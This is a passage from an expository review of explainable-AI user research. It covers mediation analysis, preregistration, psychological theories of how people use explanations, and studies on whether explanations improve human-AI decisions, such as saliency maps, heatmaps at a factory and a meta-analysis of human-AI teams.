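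More participants would not solve the problem. To measure the indirect effect as Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) define it in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, one would need to know how much a person would trust the prediction if they saw the text but had the same understanding as without it. No experiment of this kind can observe anyone in that state. They prove that when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the data alone can never rule out an indirect effect of zero, however large the sample.

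To estimate the indirect effect, researchers have to assume that, among similar people in the same condition, the level of the mediator is as good as random. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) stresses that no one can test this assumption directly, even in a randomised experiment, and calls for a sensitivity analysis. This analysis calculates how strong a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome would have to be to reduce the indirect effect to zero. Anyone who reports a mediation analysis should include a sensitivity analysis.

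Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the mechanism, because they measured perceived understanding but did not manipulate it. They also acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might have created only an illusion of understanding. Their result is compatible with the theory that explanations build trust through understanding. If trust had risen without any change in the ratings of understanding, the result could have counted against that theory. Mediation analysis is therefore useful for rejecting a theory but poor at confirming one.

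Their evidence on moderators has a similar weakness. The text increased understanding and trust more among people who seldom used XAI tools. But experience was not assigned, and experienced users may have gained less because they started closer to the top of the five-point scale.

### Experiments that change the mediator

To test an arrow that starts at understanding, researchers themselves have to change people's understanding. For the clerks, they could use a factorial design, which varies two things independently. Half of the clerks take a course until they can predict the system's advice, and a random selection within each half gets explanations.

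Theory A predicts that trained clerks will catch about half of the wrong advice without explanations, and little more with them. Theory B predicts that explanations will make both trained and untrained clerks catch less of the wrong advice. If explanations helped both groups equally, neither theory would be right.

*Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* gives an example of such a design from social psychology. The hypothesis was that people who feel worse off than others make less effort to improve themselves because they see little chance of moving up economically. The researchers varied how deprived participants felt. They also pushed the belief in upward mobility high for some participants, pushed it low for others and left it alone for the rest. If the belief is the mediator, deprivation should reduce effort mainly in the group whose belief was left free to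 vary. In a study of explanations, it is easier to hold understanding high than low, because participants keep learning from the explanation.

When researchers cannot set the mediator, they can encourage it. They might offer a random half of the clerks a bonus for predicting the system's advice, which should lead some of them to study it more closely. Imai and colleagues show that designs like this can support conclusions about a subset of the participants, but not all of them.

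All of these designs assume that the manipulation affects the outcome only through the mediator. A training course could easily violate this assumption, either by making clerks suspicious when it shows them the system's mistakes or by teaching them something about insurance claims in general. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that experiments on mediators face threats of their own and that researchers should not expect an easy answer. The course is still a much better test than a correlation between two ratings, because the team can check its weak points, for instance by asking trained and untrained clerks to decide claims without advice.

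### Fixing the theory before the data

A team that has seen its results can easily convince itself that it expected them. Suppose the insurer's study finds that clerks follow more advice and catch fewer errors. The team could then present theory B in its paper's introduction and report the finding as a confirmed prediction. Researchers call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. According to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, HARKing can happen unintentionally, through hindsight bias, and it makes a false finding more likely to be accepted as established.

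Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, the team deposits a dated description of the study in a public registry. The description should include the diagram, the measure for each construct, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people, the planned analysis and the results that would count against each arrow. If the insulin researchers had preregistered their rule for excluding outliers, readers would at least know that the results had not influenced it.

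In *HARK no more*, Cockburn, Gutwin and Dix argued for preregistering research on human-computer interaction, but few researchers did so at first. *Apéritif* reports that only 32 of the 2,874 papers at the field's CHI conference from 2018 to 2021 linked to a preregistration. That count is several years old, and Marusich et al. and Truss et al. both preregistered their experiments.

A registered plan may still be too vague to constrain how researchers interpret their results. Scheel and colleagues note that even preregistered tests rarely come with unambiguous criteria for deciding that a prediction has failed. Registration also does not fix a weak design. Truss and colleagues' registration shows that they planned their main tests before seeing the data, but it does not make it any clearer whether understanding affects trust or trust affects understanding.

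### Should early work explore first?

Many researchers would object that all this comes too soon for a young field. Scheel and colleagues argue that psychologists often test hypotheses before they are ready, and recommend spending more time on observation, description and developing measures. Researchers learn little from a test if the concepts are undefined, the measures are unproven and nobody knows under which conditions the effect should appear. A 2026 physiology article, *Prespecified analysis plans are not suitable for exploratory experimental physiology research*, goes further, calling preregistration a bureaucratic chore that will prevent discoveries.

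The objection is right about premature significance tests. XAI researchers have few validated measures, and a team that has never watched clerks use explanations may be guessing at every arrow. The team should still write down what it expects. Scheel and colleagues want researchers to clarify concepts, causal relations and boundary conditions before a test, and the six steps cover the same things. Any step the team cannot fill in shows what it needs to explore. It should watch and interview some clerks if it can give no reason for an arrow, and if a construct has no measure, it should develop one before running an experiment.

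Writing a theory down also commits researchers to less than preregistering a test of it does. *An international consensus on core reproducibility items in research* reports that experts agreed researchers should document their hypotheses and analysis plans early. The experts did not agree on preregistration, mainly because they differed over whether it suits exploratory work. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, the purpose of preregistration is to make clear which analyses are exploratory, and starting with exploration can be more efficient when there is no clear theory.

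A team cannot use the same data both to come up with a prediction and to confirm it, a mistake that *Preregistration of exploratory research* finds in many published articles. If a pilot with ten clerks suggests that explanations help only with hospital claims, the team should add the type of claim to the diagram as a moderator, register the prediction and test it on clerks who did not take part in the pilot.

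## What does psychology predict about how people use explanations?

Researchers can usually justify an arrow in a causal diagram with existing research. Psychologists and philosophers studied how people ask for explanations, learn from them and overrate them long before computers could produce any. But their evidence comes from studies outside AI, involving physics students, crossbows and pictures of fruit, so each finding is only a prediction about AI explanations until someone tests it on them.

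### Why this and not that?

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. When a diabetes patient asks why the system advises a low insulin dose, they may mean "rather than my usual dose", in which case the answer is today's temperature. The temperature would not answer the question if the patient meant "rather than no insulin". Tim Miller's 2019 review *Explanation in artificial intelligence* made this idea familiar to XAI researchers.

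The idea predicts that an explanation limited to the difference between fact and foil will be shorter, easier to follow and closer to what the person wanted to know. The insulin study could not test this, because both of its explanation styles were contrastive.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared full answers with contrastive ones, which explain why an agent did one thing instead of another. The software agents choose their actions using stored beliefs, goals and preferences. One example agent fetches coffee from a kitchen that requires a staff card. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" lists six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" lists only two: the agent had its own card, and it ranks using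 that card above borrowing one. Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, contrastive answers stayed about the same length once full answers had more than ten factors.

Winikoff then showed people six scenarios with a pancake robot and a rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 people in three groups, given full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive than with full explanations, at 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ. Perceived understanding differed in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041), and if there were no effect, six tests would still produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

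When people saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. Winikoff suggests that the contrastive explanations sometimes used the wrong foil. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. The explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which is what someone who had never thought of tossing would want to know. Winikoff offered this account after the results were in, but it follows from Lipton's idea and would be easy to test by first asking people which alternative they have in mind.

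The study supports contrastive explanations over full ones, but neither kind produced more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people given none. The study also relied entirely on self-reports about systems that behaved properly, so people's extra trust may have been unrelated to their ability to recognise good behaviour. Winikoff cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but helped people decide who was accountable for a collision.

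### Learning from examples

Research on learning suggests that some people will learn much more from examples than others. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw et al., 1994) describes an earlier study in which eight college students talked aloud while studying worked solutions to physics problems. The solutions listed steps without justifying them. The four students who later did best, with 82% of problems correct, had produced about 15 explanations of their own per example. The other four had produced about three and got 46% correct.

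Good students may simply explain more, so Chi and colleagues next prompted students to explain. They asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each of 101 sentences about blood circulation after reading it, while ten others read the text twice to make the study time roughly equal. The prompted group's test scores improved more from before the reading to after it. The students in that group who explained the most all ended up with a correct model of the circulatory system, though they may again have been the better students.

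Chi and colleagues attribute the benefit to readers filling in what a text leaves out. Their passage stated the function of only 11 of the 22 components it covered, and a text that spelled out every relation would be far too long. They also cite Webb's review of 19 studies of group learning, in which students who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations was seldom related to achievement. This should worry XAI researchers, because most of their participants only receive explanations.

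An example leaves more for the reader to infer than a rule does. Suppose an insulin system changes its advice at some temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, and a patient sees the correct advice on n days with temperatures scattered randomly across that range. The threshold must lie between the two closest temperatures that received different advice. If it is well inside the range, that interval averages about 2 × 40 / (n + 1) degrees, which is 8 degrees after nine examples and 4 after 19. A patient who is given the rule learns the exact threshold the first time, without having to see, remember and compare many examples.

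Two predictions follow from this. Rules should have a large advantage at first, which shrinks with practice. Asking people to explain each case to themselves should help those given examples more than those given rules, because examples leave more to work out. The insulin study is a weak test of both predictions, since its 18 learning trials average only three for each factor that affected the dose. Its finding that people given examples learned no more than people given no explanation may therefore hold only when people read the examples briefly and aren't prompted to explain them. A better test would vary the number of learning trials, say 18 against 72, and prompt a random half of each group to explain the advice.

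### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people believe they understand devices such as crossbows better than they do. Participants rated their understanding, tried to write out how the device worked, and then lowered their ratings. The effect was stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

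Many AI explanations make this mistake likely. For example, a feature attribution names the inputs but doesn't show how they interact. People will therefore probably feel that they understand the system after reading one, but less so once they have to explain it in words.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which red or blue shading showed how much each entry raised or lowered the predicted risk from its average of 32%. For instance, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 points. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

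| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After learning their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

With a moderator present, ratings fell significantly after the writing task, as Rozenblit and Keil would predict. Online, they barely changed until participants saw their test results. Chromik and colleagues count the whole decline as evidence of the illusion, but the drop after seeing the results is weaker evidence than the drop after the writing task. People who learn that they failed a test have good reason to lower their ratings, whether or not they were under any illusion about explanations. Participants did badly, averaging 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers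 out of eight, where guessing would give 1.86.

The online ratings ended lower than they were before anyone saw an explanation. This drop doesn't show that the explanations reduced people's understanding, because no group took the test without them. The study does show that the same person, given the same explanation, can give quite different ratings within half an hour. A researcher who asks for a rating right after the explanation will get one close to its highest value.

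### When checking is worth the effort

*Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) reports that online participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, while those with a moderator spent 9.8 minutes. The online participants made larger errors in predicting the model's output, yet they reported more understanding and were more confident in their predictions. The moderator may not be the cause, because one sample came from a university mailing list and the other from a crowdsourcing site. But the pattern fits the idea that people study an explanation only as far as it seems worth the effort.

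Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into an account of why people follow wrong advice. In their view, people weigh the cost of checking the AI against the benefit, and an explanation prevents errors only if it makes checking cheap enough. A rough version of the calculation is that a person checks when

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that a check would reveal it) × (loss avoided) > (cost of checking).

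Suppose one in five pieces of advice given to the insurance clerk is wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and each uncaught error causes ten minutes of rework. Checking then saves an average of one minute of rework per piece of advice (0.2 × 0.5 × 10 minutes). If the reason given is that the receipt is more than 90 days old, the clerk can check the date in a few seconds and will probably do so. If the reason is a chart of 30 weighted factors, the clerk will probably skip it. If the system improves so that only one piece of advice in 20 is wrong, checking saves just 15 seconds on average, and even a careful clerk will do less of it.

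Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with a simulated AI that helped people find the exit of a maze. How much people relied on wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. This is evidence against the view that people follow AI advice out of a fixed habit that explanations cannot change.

In a review, Fok and Weld make the related suggestion that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) discusses this idea for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. The maps don't show how the classifier interpreted those parts, so they often give people little to verify. People also need enough knowledge of the task to judge what they are checking.

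The account is easy to stretch after the fact, because researchers can explain almost any failure by saying that checking took too much effort. A team that relies on it should establish the effort and benefits of checking beforehand, for example by timing how long a check takes and paying a known bonus for each correct decision.

### A theory that predicts people's answers

The ideas so far predict, at best, the direction of an effect. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory that predicts the share of people who will expect the AI to give a certain answer after seeing its saliency map.

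According to the theory, people first assume that the AI will decide as they would. They then compare the AI's saliency map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. The more the AI's map resembles their map for an answer, the more they shift towards that answer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines these steps. For an image x, a saliency map e and a possible label c,

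P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / [sum of the same product over all possible labels].

P(c | x) is the prior, the belief that the AI will answer c before any explanation. The likelihood p(e | c, x) represents how well the map fits that answer, and it takes the form

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − s)).

Here s is the similarity between the AI's map and the human one. It is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. It equals the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two maps, divided by the lengths of both maps (a map's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values). The number λ sets how quickly the fit declines as the maps diverge, and is the only quantity Yang and colleagues adjusted to the data.

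The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that people's tendency to extend what they know about one thing to another falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues tested this in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), using 605,019 judgments about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. In one task, people read that one animal had a certain enzyme and rated how likely another was to have it. Exponential curves fitted the data closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise.

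#### A worked example

In this example, a photo shows a cat on a keyboard, and the AI must answer "cat" or "keyboard". The photo has four regions instead of thousands of pixels to keep the arithmetic short. All the numbers are invented.

| Region | AI's saliency map | What people would mark for "cat" | What people would mark for "keyboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's head | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat's body | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
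| Left keys | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right keys | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The length of the AI's map is √(0.25 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, and each human map has length √2 = 1.41. The similarity is therefore 0.5 / (1.5 × 1.41) = 0.24 for "cat" and 2 / (1.5 × 1.41) = 0.94 for "keyboard".

With two labels, the formula reduces to multiplying the prior odds by exp(λ × difference in similarity). Suppose λ is 3 and 20% of people expect "keyboard" before they see the map. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The map multiplies them by exp(3 × 0.71), or about 8.3, which gives odds of 2.1, so the theory predicts that 68% will expect "keyboard" after seeing it.

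Only the difference between the two similarities affects the result. If the cat were lying across the keys, so that people would mark the same area for both answers, even a faithful map would change nobody's mind. The theory also implies that an unfaithful map will mislead people if it looks like one they would draw for the wrong answer.

#### The preregistered study

Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs. An image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given. A group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and their answers served as the prior. Another 46 people also saw saliency maps, and Yang and colleagues tested the theory by predicting this group's answers. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people supplied the human maps by outlining the regions that mattered for the true label or for the other label.

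Without explanations, people expected the AI to choose the true label 73% of the time. The maps helped them when the AI was wrong and slightly hurt them when it was right:

| Share who predicted the AI's answer | No map | With map | With map, according to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| AI was right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about which answers were wrong. Across the 89 images, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual scores, though Yang and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis. The correlation somewhat overstates the theory's accuracy, because the predictions used the control group's answers, and images whose labels are hard to guess without a map are often hard to guess with one.

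The preregistered comparisons are more informative. Yang and colleagues repeatedly fitted λ to 88 images and predicted the remaining one. The full theory had a smaller average squared error than a version that used only the prior (a difference of 0.014, p = 0.006) and a version in which the fit did not steadily decline with dissimilarity (0.015, p = 0.003). So people take account of the maps in roughly the way the theory describes. The theory's advantage over a version with a cruder measure of distance between maps was smaller (0.005, p = 0.02). Yang and colleagues present this last result as support for a psychologically natural measure of similarity, but their measure also compares the maps pixel by pixel, so the contrast is less clear than they suggest.

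The first step of the theory is the least certain. People are good at naming objects in photographs, so someone who thinks "the AI sees what I see" and someone who thinks "the AI is usually right" will give the same answers. To tell these beliefs apart, researchers would need a task in which people are often wrong and know it.

For the human maps of the true labels, Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of the 160 people who outlined regions, because their outlines strayed too far from the group's average. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention. Their preregistered rule would have removed more people, and the results held under both rules. However, the theory has so far been shown to predict a group's average answer, but not the answer of a person with unusual expectations.

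Even so, it fits the suspicion that the insulin advice was too intuitive for explanations to help. If people start by assuming that the system makes decisions the way they do, an explanation can improve their predictions only where that assumption is wrong.

### When the kind of explanation makes no difference

All these ideas imply that some explanations should work better than others, but comparisons often find no difference. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the choice of XAI method had surprisingly little effect on performance, and that the task mattered more. When people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its output, the maps usually helped only if the AI was wrong, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. The maps usually helped people judge the image itself only if the AI was right.

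Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*. They had 213 people adjust the settings of a simulated egg cooker, such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude, to get a perfect soft-boiled egg within five attempts. An AI recommended settings that were slightly off. Everyone cooked three eggs with the recommendation alone and then three with an explanation of which settings to change. A third of the participants received the explanation as a bar chart, a third as a list of rules and the rest as sentences written by GPT-4.

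People succeeded with 29% of the eggs without an explanation and 54% with one. The three formats did not differ significantly in success (p = 0.47), attempts needed (p = 0.89) or perceived understanding of the recommendations (p = 0.58), so the first half of the title is based on non-significant results. The second half is also open to question because the eggs without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to prevent people from reusing the same settings, but people could still get better at using the controls and the feedback.

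How much such a result counts against a theory depends on how large a difference the theory predicted and whether the study could have ruled it out. Individual success rates with explanations had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. With 71 people per format, even if two formats had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about −10 to +10 points. That would be strong evidence against a theory that predicted a 20-point advantage for rules, but it would be compatible with one that predicted 5 points. Chakraborty and colleagues' description of the formats as "equally effective" therefore goes beyond the data.

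The theory must also have predicted a difference between the things compared. Chakraborty and colleagues generated all three formats from the same set of rules, so they mainly varied the form of the explanation and not its style. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether rules teach more than examples. The effort account would predict similar scores if all three formats made the useful settings about equally easy to find.

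Finally, averaging can hide a real effect, as in the example of the insurance clerk. The saliency maps in the study by Yang and colleagues produced a gain of 14 points when the classifier was wrong and a loss of 3 when it was right. They helped overall only because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images. If the same effects held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average change would be 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3, a loss of about 1 point, which most studies would report as no effect.

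## When can an explanation improve decisions?

Explanations have made people much more accurate in some experiments and no more accurate in others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding an explanation to the AI's output made no detectable difference. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in the 142 comparisons with an explanation and 0.65 in the 228 without.

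The data from Vaccaro and colleagues do not justify their suggestion that researchers might now pay less attention to explanations. The experiments with explanations may have used different tasks, AI systems and participants from those without, and any of these differences could hide a benefit. The estimates are also imprecise. Treating the two sets of comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.20 to +0.14 for the difference between them. This interval includes Haag's estimate that explanations add 0.09 to the effect of AI advice.

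In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later reported a meta-analysis in which AI agents find, read and code the studies. It covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is again a comparison between different studies, and one of many that the team ran without correcting for multiple testing. They treat the result as a source of hypotheses.

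Experiments that show people the same advice with and without an explanation are more informative. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations produced small gains in appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice), of 2.1 percentage points for one kind of advice and 3.8 for another. But people rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them (p = 0.515), so there was no sign that explanations helped them catch errors.

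### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found larger gains among professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, with a picture of a faultless board for reference. All of them saw an AI's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

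Only 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, so a person who approved every image would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
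|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were significant (p = 0.001 for the workers and 0.01 for the radiologists), and neither group took longer with heatmaps. The workers improved at both following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, while the radiologists improved only at following correct advice. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so their whole gain came from healthy X-rays. According to the published averages, they correctly cleared about 77% of these with heatmaps and 68% without.

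The results on wrong advice come from very few images. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. If it had been wrong on different images, the percentages could have been quite different.

Much of the gain might also have been possible without heatmaps. Someone who always copied the AI would have reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, close to what people achieved with heatmaps. Telling participants how accurate the AI was might have persuaded them to overrule it less often, but Senoner and colleagues did not give any group this information. Greater trust can't fully explain the factory workers' gain, though, because a worker who copied the AI would have rejected none of its wrong advice.

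### What people have to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, developed a framework to account for such mixed results. They distinguish three things that a person might understand about a case x:

- f(x) is the correct answer, according to the true rule of the task.
- g(x) is the model's answer, according to the model's own rule.
- z(x) is the model's error. It is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree.

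For the insurance clerk in the earlier example, f determines which claims the company should pay, g determines what the system advises, and z indicates whether that advice is wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that all the behavioural measures of understanding tested people's understanding of f, g or z. Decision accuracy measures understanding of f, forward simulation measures understanding of g, and reliance on the advice measures understanding of z.

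XAI methods usually compute an explanation from g alone. Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about such explanations.

Theorem 1 covers people who do not see the model's answer. Without an explanation, they can only guess it from the case itself. The explanation depends on how g works, so it can bring their guesses closer to the model's answer even if they know nothing about the task.

Theorem 2 covers people who do see the model's answer, as users of decision support normally do. For them, an explanation computed from g alone cannot improve their understanding of f or z any further, unless they bring knowledge of the task. The argument has three steps:

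1. The explanation is fixed by the model and the case. For anyone who has both, it contains no further evidence about the correct answer.
2. Chen and colleagues assume that g(x) is the best answer the model can give. The explanation therefore can't contain a better answer that the model has failed to use.
3. People who know nothing about the task have nothing to compare the explanation with, so their best option is to follow the model's answer.

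Suppose an AI advises a new clerk, "Refuse, because the receipt is more than 90 days old." The clerk learns something about the AI but cannot tell whether the advice is wrong without knowing that hospital patients are entitled to more time. Theorem 2 implies that a person and an AI cannot achieve complementary performance (doing better together than either does alone) if the person lacks knowledge of the task.

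The theorem treats the person's knowledge as fixed, but if the new clerk found out after each decision whether it was correct, they might notice that advice citing the 90-day limit is often wrong for hospital patients. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions with feedback on outcomes. None of them tested the effect of the feedback by giving it to only some participants.

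#### Emulation and discovery

How much people know depends partly on the kind of task. In an emulation task, human judgment defines the correct answer, as when a model learns to name the objects in photographs. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting who will commit another crime, people don't fully know the true rule. Chen and colleagues regard these as two ends of a spectrum.

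In a pure emulation task, people already know the answer and can check the advice against it, so they don't need an explanation. Inspecting circuit boards is close to pure emulation, because anyone who looks at the right spot can see that a part is missing. Yet heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, the gain was almost as large, at 6.3 points. The framework does not include effort, but a worker with about ten seconds per board can't inspect every component, so the heatmap probably helped by showing where to look.

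Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which knowledge can make an explanation useful in discovery tasks. People may use what they already know to judge whether the model relies on relevant information and whether that information should affect the prediction the way it does. For example, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely can doubt a prediction that treats it as a sign of risk. An explanation may also teach people something new. In one set of reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because paid writers who had to invent a stay named the city instead of giving details such as the street. A reader who works this out from the highlighted word has learned part of f.

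Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that fits the idea that knowledge of the task matters. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Across all their data, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

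#### The income experiment

To study the role of prior knowledge, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people online to judge from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles in which the two factors suggested opposite answers, such as a 24-year-old with a master's degree or a 47-year-old who had only finished middle school. The researchers set each prediction themselves, without a real AI, and highlighted either age or education as the more important factor. For 106 of the participants, they replaced the names of the factors with "feature A" and "feature B", so that these people could not use what they knew about incomes.

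The group with anonymized features agreed with 70.6% of the model's predictions, and the other group agreed with 54.3% (p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on a model when they lack intuitions about the task.

The 54.3% depends heavily on the researchers' choice of predictions, half of which contradicted common sense. Seventy participants held the expected beliefs that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. They agreed with 87% of the predictions that fit these beliefs and 24% of those that didn't. If most of the predictions had been sensible, the people who knew what the features meant would probably have agreed more often than the anonymized group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that knowledge makes people selective, but not the claim that it makes them rely less on AI in general.

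The explanations had a much smaller effect. When a prediction fit their beliefs, these 70 people agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age (p = 0.017). Each person saw two profiles of each kind, so the difference is ten answers out of 140.

The experiment also measured agreement rather than accuracy, since the researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong. Every participant received explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. Theorem 2 predicts that explanations can raise accuracy only for people who know what the features mean. A direct test would need correct answers to score against and, for both the anonymized and the ordinary features, a group that received predictions without explanations.

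### How much is there to gain?

Chen and colleagues' framework tells a team what participants need to know, but not how large an improvement to expect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to calculate an upper limit. A team first describes the decision in four parts:

- The state, s, is the fact that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a claim is valid.
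- The action, a, is what the decision-maker can choose, such as paying or refusing.
- The utility, u(a, s), is how good each action is in each state, such as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.
- The information model gives the probability of each combination of state and available information.

The team then imagines an ideal reader who knows all these probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If this reader cannot look at individual cases, the best they can do is to take the same action every time. The resulting score is the rational baseline:

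R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

If the reader can see the features x of each case, they can choose a different action for each. Their average score is then the benchmark:

R_X = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ].

Nobody who has the same information can do better on average.

The utilities can assign different values to different mistakes. In a medical example, Guo and colleagues give a biopsy the value 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and give no biopsy the value 0.5 in either case. The ideal reader then orders a biopsy only if the disease is more likely than not. With data from hospital records and chest X-rays, the benchmark exceeded the baseline by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline.

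#### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation never raises the ideal reader's score. The explanation is computed from the case and the model's answer, so a reader who has both could in principle compute it too. Once the case and the answer are known, the explanation is the same whatever the true state is, so seeing it cannot change the reader's beliefs about the state. The same is true of the model's answer if the reader sees everything the model sees.

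So anyone who provides an explanation is assuming that people fail to extract all the useful information from a case by themselves. This is usually a safe assumption, but the size of the failure varies from task to task. Guo and colleagues define three values to measure what an explanation could add and what it does add:

| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R_X − R₀ | How much the information in each case could improve decisions |
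| Human-complementary | R_X − R_H | How much of that information people's decisions without the explanation have not yet captured |
| Behavioral | B₁ − B₀ | How much better people actually decide with the explanation (B₁) than without it (B₀) |

R_H is the score of an ideal reader who sees only people's decisions and knows how often each kind of decision is right. Guo and colleagues call this a calibrated baseline.

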